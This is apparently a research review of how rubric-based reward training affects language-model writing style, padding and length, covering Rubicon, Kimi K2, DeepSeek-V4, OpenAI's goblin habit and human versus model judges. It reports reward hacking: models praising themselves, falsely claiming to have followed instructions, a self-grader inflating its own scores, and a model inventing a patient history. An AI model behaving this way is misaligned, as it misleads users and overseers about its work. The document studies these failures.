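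Rubicon provides some evidence that openings such as "Great question!" are associated with high rewards. It doesn't show whether the grader rewarded the flattery itself or whether flattering answers happened to be better in other ways. Huang and colleagues report that the filter made longer training possible, but they don't say how common either habit was before or after they added it.

Rubicon-preview scored higher than its starting model on several writing and empathy tests, including Creative Writing v3 (81.9, up from 77.8), WritingBench (80.1, up from 75.7) and EQ-Bench3 (79.6, up from 73.4). Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 83.6 to 81.7. *WritingBench* has one language model write criteria for each request and a second score the answer against them, so a gain there partly reflects skill at the kind of grading Rubicon-preview was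 trained on. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings and say the benchmarks didn't consistently reflect them.

The evidence for more natural style consists of sample answers, and a prominent one suggests that the style became less natural. Asked when it has felt most alive, the starting model says it has no such moments and asks the user the same question. Rubicon-preview invents a solo trek in the Swiss Alps. It describes its body as "a symphony of ache", each step as "a testament to the fragile, glorious act of living", and snowflakes as dancing like tiny stars. Three times it denies one thing to assert a grander one, such as calling the mountain "not a challenge to conquer, but a companion". The researchers present this answer directly after the Plain Narrative rubric, and it breaks almost every point the rubric makes about language.

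The ornate style may come from a second rubric. For creative and empathetic tasks, the researchers also used a "soft rubric" that rewards "linguistic sophistication, and overall rhetorical artistry". The Alpine answer fits this rubric much better than the first. If both contributed to the reward, the model may have followed the one that was easier to satisfy visibly. Otherwise, the grader must have failed to recognise plain writing, or training must have changed the style too little for the rubric to matter.

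We can learn less about wording from other experiments. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges overwhelmingly preferred the rubric-trained model's writing to the starting model's, but they were comparing whole texts, not just the wording. *IP-GRM for Creative Writing*, a developers' page, describes an 8-billion-parameter writing model trained with GRPO. Its grader sets out principles for a request separately from judging the answer, so the answer can't influence them. This would stop a grader from making up principles to justify a high score for a florid answer, but the answer could still score well under a principle that asks for vivid prose.

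### Whether graders can judge style

A rubric for natural prose can't be more reliable than the grader that applies it. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, used nonsense to test OpenAI's models as graders. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them repeatedly, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10.

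The models consistently rated the nonsense above the plain text. One extreme version, which scored highly, included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The effect held from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and with reasoning switched on. Adding such phrases to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. If so, the fix covered those phrases but didn't change GPT's preference for that kind of writing.

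The 2026 tests had not gone through peer review and cover only one company's models. They also aren't an independent replication, because they repeat Heilig's own earlier work. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who had no part in the research, doubts that people are very different from the models, and a comparison with human readers would help to settle that. The result still matters for rubric training, because a grader that prefers florid writing would reward it whenever a criterion mentions vividness or literary quality. Heilig warns that this preference could pass from one generation of models to the next as companies use models to judge other models' work.

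Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured a different weakness, the tendency to favor style over substance. They used the hard part of RM-Bench, in which the worse answer of each pair is the more stylish one. Two graders of 8 billion parameters had to pick the better answer in each of 300 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. They did this with and without rubrics that their starting models had written. GPT-5 had sorted these rubrics into good and poor ones.

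| Grader | No rubric | Random rubric | Poor rubric | Good rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3% | 48.3% | 39.6% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 49.3% | 74.7% |

Without a rubric, one grader did no better than guessing. A typical self-written rubric made almost no difference, and both graders did worse with a poor rubric than with none. Good rubrics helped a lot, though the table probably overstates how much, because GPT-5 sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the better answer from the worse one.

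The test shows that small graders have difficulty ignoring style. Recognising natural style is a different skill that has received less attention. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks don't evaluate reward models for writing, and introduce one that does. Some developers avoid the problem by dividing the grading. Shan and Shao describe an audio model, Step-Audio-R1.5, for which rubrics cover whether it includes required content, keeps a consistent persona and remembers instructions, while ordinary preference comparisons cover tone and naturalness.

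### Preference data, copied text and narrowing

The evidence that preference data causes unnatural phrasing is most direct for overused words, because Juzek and Ward tested raters on the words themselves, and weaker for other habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) covers the emphatic correction, in which a writer denies one description to assert another, as in the lines about the mountain. It calls preference training "probably the decisive" source of the pattern's overuse, but describes this as an inference from the research on single words, not backed by a comparison of base and tuned models.

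*Artificial Epanorthosis* also points to the marketing copy and motivational posts in the training text, and to a model's inability to delete a word it has written. Neither explains the gap that Reinhart and colleagues found, because Llama's base models also learned from web text and write one word at a time, yet their style is close to human. Post-training could still amplify the effects of these factors.

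Models may also copy each other's habits, because developers often use one model's answers as examples for another. A habit could spread this way without any rater preferring it. *llm style* reports that Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) greatly reduced the difference between model-written and human tweets by finetuning the models on real ones. If a model can pick up human style from examples, it can presumably pick up another model's style too. The 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno found across models from different developers are consistent with copying, but shared preference data would explain them equally well.

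Models' styles haven't completely converged, though. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of particular people. Each model's reviews formed their own cluster on a map of stylistic similarity, so its style remained recognisable even when it was asked to imitate someone else.

Copying AI text in pretraining seems to have mattered little for Llama 3, since its base models wrote much as people do, but it may matter more for later models. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), also summarised in *llm style*, used a detector to estimate that 29% of US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026 contained AI writing. A base model trained on such text would already have some of the habits that earlier models picked up in post-training.

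A third possibility is that a model may settle on one acceptable way of saying things during reinforcement learning. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares two generations of models with *New York Times* articles from two different years. The newspaper's English hardly changed, but the newer, instruction-tuned models used less varied grammar and, above all, less varied vocabulary than the older models without that tuning. The two generations also differ in age, size and data, so the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the difference.

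Narrowing explains why a model repeats a phrase better than it explains why the model chose that phrase. A model that always opened with "Yes" would also have narrowed, and few readers would object. Something else has to favour "tapestry" over a plainer word, and narrowing can then turn that mild preference into constant use. The templates that took over late in the *Rubric Dropout* runs could have formed this way, with the rubric and grader creating the preference.

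### What rubrics could add

Models trained without rubric rewards already wrote in the dense, formal style, so rubrics can at most maintain it, strengthen it or add new habits. An early case suggests that written criteria can produce stock language. Shan and Shao report that Constitutional AI led to boilerplate and overly harsh replies when training went too far.

Rubrics for individual prompts usually give the model little reason to write well. In the instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model, the lowest positive category is "Nice-to-have style or extra depth". Good phrasing therefore carries little weight, and it is grouped with extra depth, which can become padding. When two answers meet the same criteria under a rubric like this, which wording is favored depends on the grader's tastes and on chance.

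Penalising length to reduce padding may make a model's prose denser. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected 1,428 replies from 120 conversations between chat models and a simulated user, who wrote short, casual messages and sometimes pushed back. As *llm style* summarises the findings, most of the models used more stacked nouns ("patient safety monitoring protocol") than people do, and left more distance between words that belong together. The researchers then finetuned a Qwen2.5 model with a penalty on length. Afterwards it used some of the denser constructions more often, presumably because they convey the same meaning in fewer words.

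Developers who deduct points for every character could therefore get shorter answers that are harder to read. The same risk applies, less obviously, to FORK, which counts sentences. A model could improve its precision by packing two facts into one sentence, and the reward would include no penalty for the clumsy result.

### Experiments that vary only the rubric

None of these studies isolates the effect of a rubric on phrasing. CHERRL comes close because its runs differ only in the planted bonus, but that bonus represents a biased grader and does not change the rubric. *AdvancedIF* compares training with and without two extra criteria, but its evidence on wording is a few examples of self-praise, which is only one kind of stilted phrasing.

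Huang and colleagues trained one model only on creative and empathetic tasks and another only on following instructions. The first lost 5.9 points on IFEval, and the second lost 2.2 on EQ-Bench3. But the two models were trained on different tasks as well as different rubrics, and the researchers compared test scores, not wording. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compares Rubicon-preview with another model built from the same Qwen3 model, but notes that the two also differ in training data, reward and settings.

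Kawabata and Sugawara kept the training method the same and changed the grader. A Qwen3 model trained on the verdicts of their rubric-using grader had a length-controlled win rate of 40.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 38.2% for one trained on the verdicts of a grader without rubrics. The higher win rate doesn't show whether the answers also sounded more natural.

Much of the material needed to test this already exists. Gunjal and colleagues trained matching models with and without rubrics, and Ryu and colleagues trained a series of models that differed only in the reward. Researchers could count Biber's features and the overused words in the answers of those models and the starting model. The counts would show how much of the change in wording comes from the rubric and how much comes from reinforcement learning with any model as the grader. Readers would still have to judge whether the wording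 had become worse.

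## Evidence from released chat models

Most of the training experiments used small open models, which may not behave like the large ones people talk to every day. Two developers of large models, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have said they train on rubrics and described how they control length or tone. OpenAI has traced a verbal habit in ChatGPT to a reward, but doesn't say whether that reward came from a rubric.

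### Kimi K2's rules against praise

The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, by July 2025, the month the two papers arguing for rubric rewards came out. During training, an answer key or a test determined the reward for tasks with checkable results. For writing and other open-ended requests, K2 wrote several answers to each prompt, and a version of K2 trained as a critic ranked them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics.

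The rubrics included general standards for a good reply, bans intended to stop reward hacking, and criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics could be mandatory, but the critic could weigh the others against its learned preferences. K2's reward therefore combined rubrics with a preference signal instead of adding up points as the HealthBench and RubricHub rewards do.

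The general standards also reward different things from most of the medical rubrics. One favours succinct answers and discourages long lists unless the request needs them. Another favours natural conversation in a suitable tone. A third penalises flattery and remarks about the question itself. The short ibuprofen answer, which lost points for leaving out two stock cautions, would probably score well on the first standard.

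Moonshot banned K2's answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good or how they fulfilled the request. It added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Meta and Ant Group also had to ban self-praise, so at least three companies that trained on rubrics have had this problem. Moonshot does not report how often K2 broke these rules before or after the bans, so their effect is unknown.

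Moonshot acknowledges that, as a side effect, the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. It says this is because the bans discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and because the clarity standard rewards a single definite answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Neither ban mentions hedging in its published form, so the critic may apply the rule on self-assessment more broadly than its wording suggests.

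Removing hedges could matter to someone with kidney disease who asks about ibuprofen. In the reply "Probably not, but ask your pharmacist, because it depends on how well your kidneys work", the words "probably" and "depends" carry information. A grader that treats hedges as filler would push the model to drop them. The rubrics in Scale AI's medical run had the opposite effect. After training, the model met far more of the criteria for safety disclaimers. Rubric training can therefore produce too many cautions or too few, depending on what the rubric rewards.

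### Models that grade their own answers

Moonshot extended this kind of grading to coding and search tasks in K2's successor, Kimi K2.5. The grading criteria include whether an answer has an appropriate level of detail. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks, hoping to prevent the model from overfitting to any one of them.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has also replaced the older reward models that return a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training on rubric-guided data with a "generative reward model", a language model that reasons about an answer to score it. The model being trained also does the grading, and reinforcement learning improves its judgement along with its writing. DeepSeek says the method needs only a small set of human annotations and gives highly robust scores.

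Self-grading is a risk for style because a model will reward its own habits if it gives high scores to the phrases it tends to write. Ansari and colleagues found that models tend to favour their own answers, and in Heilig's tests some models favoured florid nonsense. A grader from a different model family might not have the same preferences, although many models have similar ones.

Moonshot continually updates K2's critic on tasks with checkable answers to keep it accurate, and expects this to improve the critic's subjective judgement as well. These updates may help the critic identify sound reasoning or false claims, but a correct proof provides little information about whether "tapestry" belongs in a news report. Comparing a version of K2 trained with its own critic to one trained with an outside grader would show how much self-grading affects its prose.

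### Rewards that limit length

Moonshot also limited length directly when it trained K2. It set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and answers that exceeded the limit were cut short and lost reward. Moonshot explained that reinforcement learning often makes answers much longer, which can help with hard reasoning but is seldom worth the extra length elsewhere. Answers also get longer when rewards come from answer keys, so a rubric isn't necessarily the reason a newer model writes more than its predecessor.

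For reasoning tasks, K2.5 uses a more selective method called Toggle. During some stretches of training, it changes the reward $r$ for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as follows:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } \bar r(x)<\lambda \ \text{ or } \ |y|\le b(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the model's attempts at the question, $\lambda$ is a threshold, $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $b(x)$ is a token budget. Moonshot sets the budget before training, at a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers.

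Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the budget for a problem is 6,000 tokens. If 14 of 16 attempts are correct, the average of 0.875 exceeds the threshold, so a correct attempt of 9,000 tokens earns nothing. If only five are correct, the budget doesn't apply and the same attempt earns full reward. Training alternates between periods with and without this rule because Moonshot found that models trained under a rigid budget often couldn't make use of extra length on hard problems.

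In a test on K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, Toggle shortened output by an average of 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. When Moonshot applied Toggle only to mathematics and programming, the model's output also became shorter on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

Toggle penalises length more severely than OpenAI's deduction per character, because an answer that exceeds the budget loses the whole reward. But Toggle would be hard to combine with a long rubric, because it sets the budget from answers that earned full marks, and few answers meet every criterion when there are 26. A developer could use the best-scoring answers instead, but under a coverage reward those may already be padded.

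Moonshot's reasoning models produced shorter outputs from one generation to the next. The table shows the average output tokens per problem, in thousands, with test scores in brackets.

| Test | K2 Thinking | K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30 (94.5) | 25 (96.1) |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 35 (89.4) | 27 (95.4) |
| HMMT, November 2025 (mathematics) | 32 (89.2) | 24 (91.1) |
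| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 37 (78.6) | 36 (81.8) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25 (82.6) | 18 (85.0) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 13 (84.5) | 14 (87.6) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 29 (23.9) | 24 (31.5) |

K2.5 averaged 24,000 tokens across the seven tests, about 16% fewer than the 28,700 averaged by the model it replaced, and it scored higher on every test. It still wrote more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged about 14,000 tokens on the same tests.

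But these figures are little evidence about padding in chat. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number, so nearly all of the tokens must be reasoning. A model could reason more briefly and still add needless cautions to its final reply. To measure padding, a developer would have to give successive models the same everyday questions and count only the tokens in the final answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's short health answers in the earlier comparison show that a current model can be brief, but one model at one time can't establish a trend.

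Length also depends on the mode a user selects. DeepSeek-V4 has three reasoning modes, each trained with its own length penalty and context limit. In the most thorough mode, the system prompt (hidden text that precedes the conversation) also instructs the model to take no shortcuts and write out its entire deliberation. Two people using the same model may therefore see very different amounts of reasoning, so a comparison of two model generations needs to hold the mode fixed.

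### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a verbal habit traced to a reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI examined the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in metaphors. A "little goblin" might be charming once, but it becomes stilted when repeated across many answers.

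The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the setting as without it. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

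To look for another cause, OpenAI compared how each reward signal scored answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that tasks that tend to produce mentions of goblins also happen to earn high rewards. It doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. The reward was supposed to favour playful answers, and if those mentioned goblins more often, the words could spread even if the reward didn't favour them directly.

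The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which had been rewarded for it. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it. For instance, if mentions rose from 1 to 5 per hundred answers with the prompt, they might rise from 1 to 5 per ten thousand without it. Similarly, a rubric that rewards safety warnings in medical answers could also make warnings more common in recipes. The goblin case makes such spillover from rubrics plausible but doesn't measure it.

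OpenAI also describes how a habit can persist after training stops rewarding it, if a model's answers are used to finetune later models. The finetuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It then removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered them out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

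The fall in March doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because withdrawing the personality also removed its prompt. Training the same model with and without the reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The case still supports the finding from CHERRL that a biased reward can spread a stock phrase, here in a product where OpenAI introduced the bias by accident.

The goblin example is much weaker evidence about rubrics, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the personality reward came from written criteria, a model trained on preferences, or something else. A criterion such as "uses playful language" could have encouraged mentions of goblins, since they are an easy way to meet it, but so could raters who liked the first few mentions.

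### The writing in GPT-5.2

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different explanation for poor prose. Asked at a meeting with developers about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) dates the meeting to Monday, 26 January.

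Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that Altman said OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first, and describes his explanation as one of limited resources. He hoped later versions would write better than GPT-4.5. These reports don't link the problem to a rubric, a preference signal or any other particular reward.

Neglect can cause bad writing without reward hacking. In the goblin case, a reward encouraged a habit that nobody wanted, whereas with GPT-5.2, by Altman's account, the company gave good writing too little attention. Progress in coding is easier to measure than progress in prose, so a company, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, may give coding more of its limited attention even if none of its rewards encourages bad writing. Rubrics might help in that situation by giving prose some weight, provided the grader can recognise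 good prose.

### Tracing a habit back to its cause

DeepSeek-V4 shows how hard it can be to link a released model's habits to one reward. DeepSeek first trained specialist models in different subjects with finetuning and reinforcement learning. It then combined more than ten of them through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the teachers' word probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity to minimise as

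$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$, $w_i$ is that teacher's weight and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models. No rubric score appears in this formula, so rubrics affect the final model only through what they taught the specialists.

Suppose one teacher opens half of its answers with "Great question!" and another opens 1% that way. If they are otherwise identical and weighted equally on the same prompts, the formula is smallest when the final model uses the phrase about 9% of the time. But DeepSeek intends the model to learn from whichever specialist suits the task, so the phrase could remain common on one kind of question and rare on the rest. Someone who noticed it in the final model couldn't tell which teacher it came from, or whether that teacher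 had learned it from a rubric.

Before reinforcement learning, Kimi K2.5 learned to imitate answers from K2, K2 Thinking and other Moonshot models. K2's rules against praise may therefore influence K2.5 through those answers, even on tasks where the newer graders use other rubrics.

The computing system can also affect answer length. DeepSeek sometimes has to interrupt a model while it is writing training answers. It warns that restarting those answers from scratch would favour short ones, because long answers are more likely to be interrupted. If a model writes 500-token and 2,000-token answers equally often, and each 500 tokens carries a 10% chance of interruption, restarting would reduce the long answers from half to about 42% of those completed. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as the model writes it. Otherwise, the model could drift towards shorter answers even if the reward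 did not favour them.

The known cases also depend on what people notice. An OpenAI safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins in replies and asked colleagues to include the word in their check. People are more likely to remember a goblin in a reply about software than yet another reminder to consult a professional. Readers who find a reply slightly too long may skim it and say nothing, while those who dislike a new model's style have a reason to post about it. Complaints can reveal a habit, but not how many readers mind it or whether padding is more common in models trained on rubrics.

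## What human readers prefer

Blind comparisons, in which people don't know which model wrote which answer, also include the preferences of readers who never complain. Most of the training experiments used other models as judges, but at least two teams have had specialists compare a rubric-trained model with its starting model, one on research plans and the other on medical consultations.

Both groups of specialists preferred the trained model, whereas the judges working without a rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* preferred the starting model's medical answers. However, both teams that used specialists had penalised excess length during training, so their results suggest that people can like rubric-trained answers when length is kept down, not that they like padding.

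### Research plans judged by researchers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Language models extracted the research goals from published papers and wrote ten criteria for each. During GRPO training, a fixed copy of the starting model graded the plans.

In early experiments, the plans became much longer. In response, the researchers limited plans to 750 words, though the model could reason at any length beforehand. Exceeding the limit subtracts 1 from a reward that otherwise runs from 0 to 1, so even a perfect plan gets a reward of 0 if it is too long. The average answer in Scale AI's strong medical run was about 950 words, which would have exceeded this limit.

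For the human test, 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans. They were allotted 45 minutes per judgement, or 225 hours in total. In a pilot, the team had caught one annotator using a language model, so they hid instructions in white text in the guidelines. If anyone pasted the task into a chatbot, the reply would contain a telltale phrase.

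| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results if followed to the word? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why? | 43.7% |
| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

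The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the starting model's for two. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained plan, we would expect about 34 such goals for the trained model and three for the starting model. The experts therefore clearly tended to prefer the trained model, but they agreed little about which plans were better. The later conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds a comparison with a much larger model, Grok-4-Thinking, in which experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals.

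The quality of the rubrics may explain part of this success. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, and when most criteria describe something the reader needs, a plan that meets more of them is usually better. The rubric on nursemaid's elbow, by contrast, required a section title and repeated technical terms, which few readers would consider necessary.

### Unnecessary steps within a word limit

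The experts objected mainly to unnecessary steps and complexity. A word limit doesn't restrict how much work a model proposes. "Repeat the experiment on three more datasets" is only seven words, but it could take a student weeks. If the extra datasets wouldn't change the conclusion, the sentence is padding, and it mostly wastes the time of the person who carries out the plan.

Goel and colleagues had included a rule against this. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also satisfied seven general guidelines, one of which required it to be efficient and not needlessly complex. In principle, this is a stronger deterrent than one extra criterion at the end of a long list, because needless complexity can make the plan fail any criterion it affects.

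But the grader applied the efficiency guideline badly. During training, its ratings of the plans' efficiency rose, while ratings from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, fell. The experts' verdicts were consistent with the stronger model's ratings. This shows the risk of self-grading, since a fault that the starting model couldn't detect became more common in the trained one.

The other guidelines may also have encouraged complexity. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without the seven guidelines. Model judges preferred the plans from the model trained with the guidelines in 69.1% of comparisons, but rated them more feasible in only 28.6%. Several guidelines call for specific detail, a justification or protection against overlooked flaws, and a model can satisfy each of these by adding to the plan. The one guideline favouring economy apparently didn't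 outweigh them.

The researchers chose the model from step 100 for the human test, so the experts also didn't see what longer training would have produced. After about 120 steps, the grader's scores kept rising but Claude 4 Sonnet's no longer rose with them, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. A team without a stronger model to check the scores against could easily have trained for longer and shown its experts worse plans.

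### Consultations judged by physicians

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google, 2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct medical consultations with simulated patients. A grader scored 26 aspects of each consultation, including the diagnosis, the treatment plan and whether the questions sounded natural. The maximum total score was 3 points, and conversational style could contribute up to a third of a point.

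The reward also penalised long consultations. The deduction rose from 0.1 points at 30 turns to a full point at 40, three times as much as good style could earn. Without this penalty, the researchers report, the model worked through an exhaustive list of symptoms instead of asking questions that would test a likely diagnosis, which is similar to padding in a written answer. Even with the penalty, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23.

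Board-certified physicians then compared the two models' consultations on 97 clinician-designed cases. Both models ran in the same software, which the developers had tuned for the starting model.

| Quality | Trained model preferred | Starting model preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Naturalness and conversational tone | 47.4% | 3.1% | 49.5% |
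| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 8.2% | 62% |
| Safety of the treatment plan | 42.3% | 3.1% | 54.6% |

The physicians preferred the trained model most strongly for how completely it gathered information, favouring it in 90.7% of cases. This doesn't mean they would want longer written answers, because asking another question can uncover a fact that changes the diagnosis, while adding a paragraph can only give the reader information the model already had.

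The naturalness figures favour the rubric-trained model and are unusually direct human evidence on stilted phrasing. The reward for natural questioning may have helped, but the researchers report no run without it. Physicians also judged 99 of 100 cases realistic, from which the researchers conclude that neither model sounded "artificial or stilted". This is weaker evidence because the physicians were asked how realistic the interactions with simulated patients were.

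In a separate blinded review of 100 cancer cases, oncologists praised the trained model's more targeted questions but complained that it often asked several at once. They thought this could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis and lead to less complete replies. In a published training consultation about swollen lips, for example, the model asks about allergies and, in the same message, whether any relatives have had unexplained swelling. The patient mentions a penicillin allergy, and the model moves on without learning about the relatives.

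The length penalty may have contributed, because it counts turns, not questions. A model can avoid the penalty by putting three questions into one turn, just as it can meet a word limit with a plan that requires too much work. But the researchers had told the simulated patients to answer only the first of several questions, which should have discouraged the model from grouping them. They don't report how often the model did this before training.

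### Judging an answer and using it

The people in these tests judged plans and consultations that they didn't have to use. When Goel and colleagues asked experts which plan would lead to better results, they told them to assume that someone would follow it "to the word". Under that assumption, unnecessary steps do little harm, and the trained model won 73.4% of the time. A student with one month and a small computing budget might do better with the simpler plan, because they could finish it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test doesn't show which would have worked better in practice.

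Side-by-side comparison may also favour the longer answer for reasons that don't apply in ordinary use. Someone who read only the short ibuprofen reply would probably not notice that it lacked the line about persistent symptoms, but a judge who saw both replies would. The judge is also paid to read both answers in full, so the extra length may bother them less than it would a user who just wants to know whether to take a tablet.

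Readers may also find, when they use an answer, that material they took for padding was useful. A warning about combining medicines may seem tiresome until the reader buys a cold remedy a week later. A rating collected straight after reading would miss that benefit, and would also miss the weeks lost if the answer led to an unnecessary experiment. To measure both, researchers would have to ask people again after they had acted on the answer, and record what they did as well as what they thought of the writing.

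In one case from Liévin and colleagues, the patient and the clinician needed different amounts of detail. The patient had symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood to the brain. The starting model asked one question, advised emergency care, and later invented a medical history for its clinical note. The trained model also asked about risk factors and family history, without meaningfully delaying the referral. The patient mainly needed to get to hospital quickly, so further questions would have been harmful if they had caused a delay. The real history was useful to the clinician taking over, who could have been dangerously misled by the invented one.

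Specialists may tolerate more material than the public because they can pick out what matters. An oncologist can skim a list of ten possible tests and find the two that apply, but a patient may not know which of ten warnings is urgent, and each additional warning makes the important one harder to find. If so, extra material is most useful when the reader has a decision that depends on it and knows enough to find it. It is most likely to be padding when the question was narrow, the reader is a layperson and the addition would apply to almost anyone.

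Neither human test can confirm that for written answers to the public, because the judges were researchers and physicians, and the physicians were reading other people's consultations. Juzek and Ward recruited a broader group but matched their abstracts for length, so their results can't show whether readers mind padding. The clearest gap is in written medical advice, where model judges rated the padding as severe but patients haven't compared the same answers.

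### How well model judges predict people's choices

Goel and colleagues also had three models compare the plans, using the same instructions as the experts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's plans and how well the judge agreed with the experts' majority verdicts. Cohen's κ measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The preprints cover eight quantitative fields, including physics and economics.

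| Judge | Machine learning | Preprints | Medical research | Agreement with experts | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 70.0% | not tested | not tested | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% | 50.0% | 0.08 |

A judge could reach 75% agreement without reading the plans. If each expert independently preferred the trained plan 70% of the time, the majority would prefer it for about 78% of goals, so a judge that always chose the trained plan would match the majority more often than any of these models did. κ corrects for this, and only GPT-5-Thinking's κ is well above chance. On unnecessary steps and complexity, the question closest to padding, κ was between 0.16 and 0.23 for all three models. These models date from 2025, so newer judges may do better.

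Outside machine learning, a different judge could reverse the conclusion. For medical research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking preferred the trained model's plans, while Claude 4 Sonnet preferred the starting model's. Yet when Claude 4 Sonnet graded the same kind of plans against rubrics, it accepted 43.5% of the criteria for the trained model and 38.8% for the starting model. Claude 4 Sonnet thus reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, as the panel did in Scale AI's experiment. No physician or medical researcher compared these plans, so it isn't clear which verdict readers would share. Experts did judge the machine learning plans, and they were more favourable to the trained model than Claude 4 Sonnet was.

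Models are better substitutes for people on narrower questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that its reference graders agreed with experts on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another. Even on individual criteria, agreement depends on the instructions. In the study of research plans, the model judges accepted only 22% to 49% of the criteria that the experts had marked as met, but agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' rejections. The models were instructed to reject a criterion if the plan broke any of the seven guidelines, while the experts tended to give credit for an imperfect attempt.

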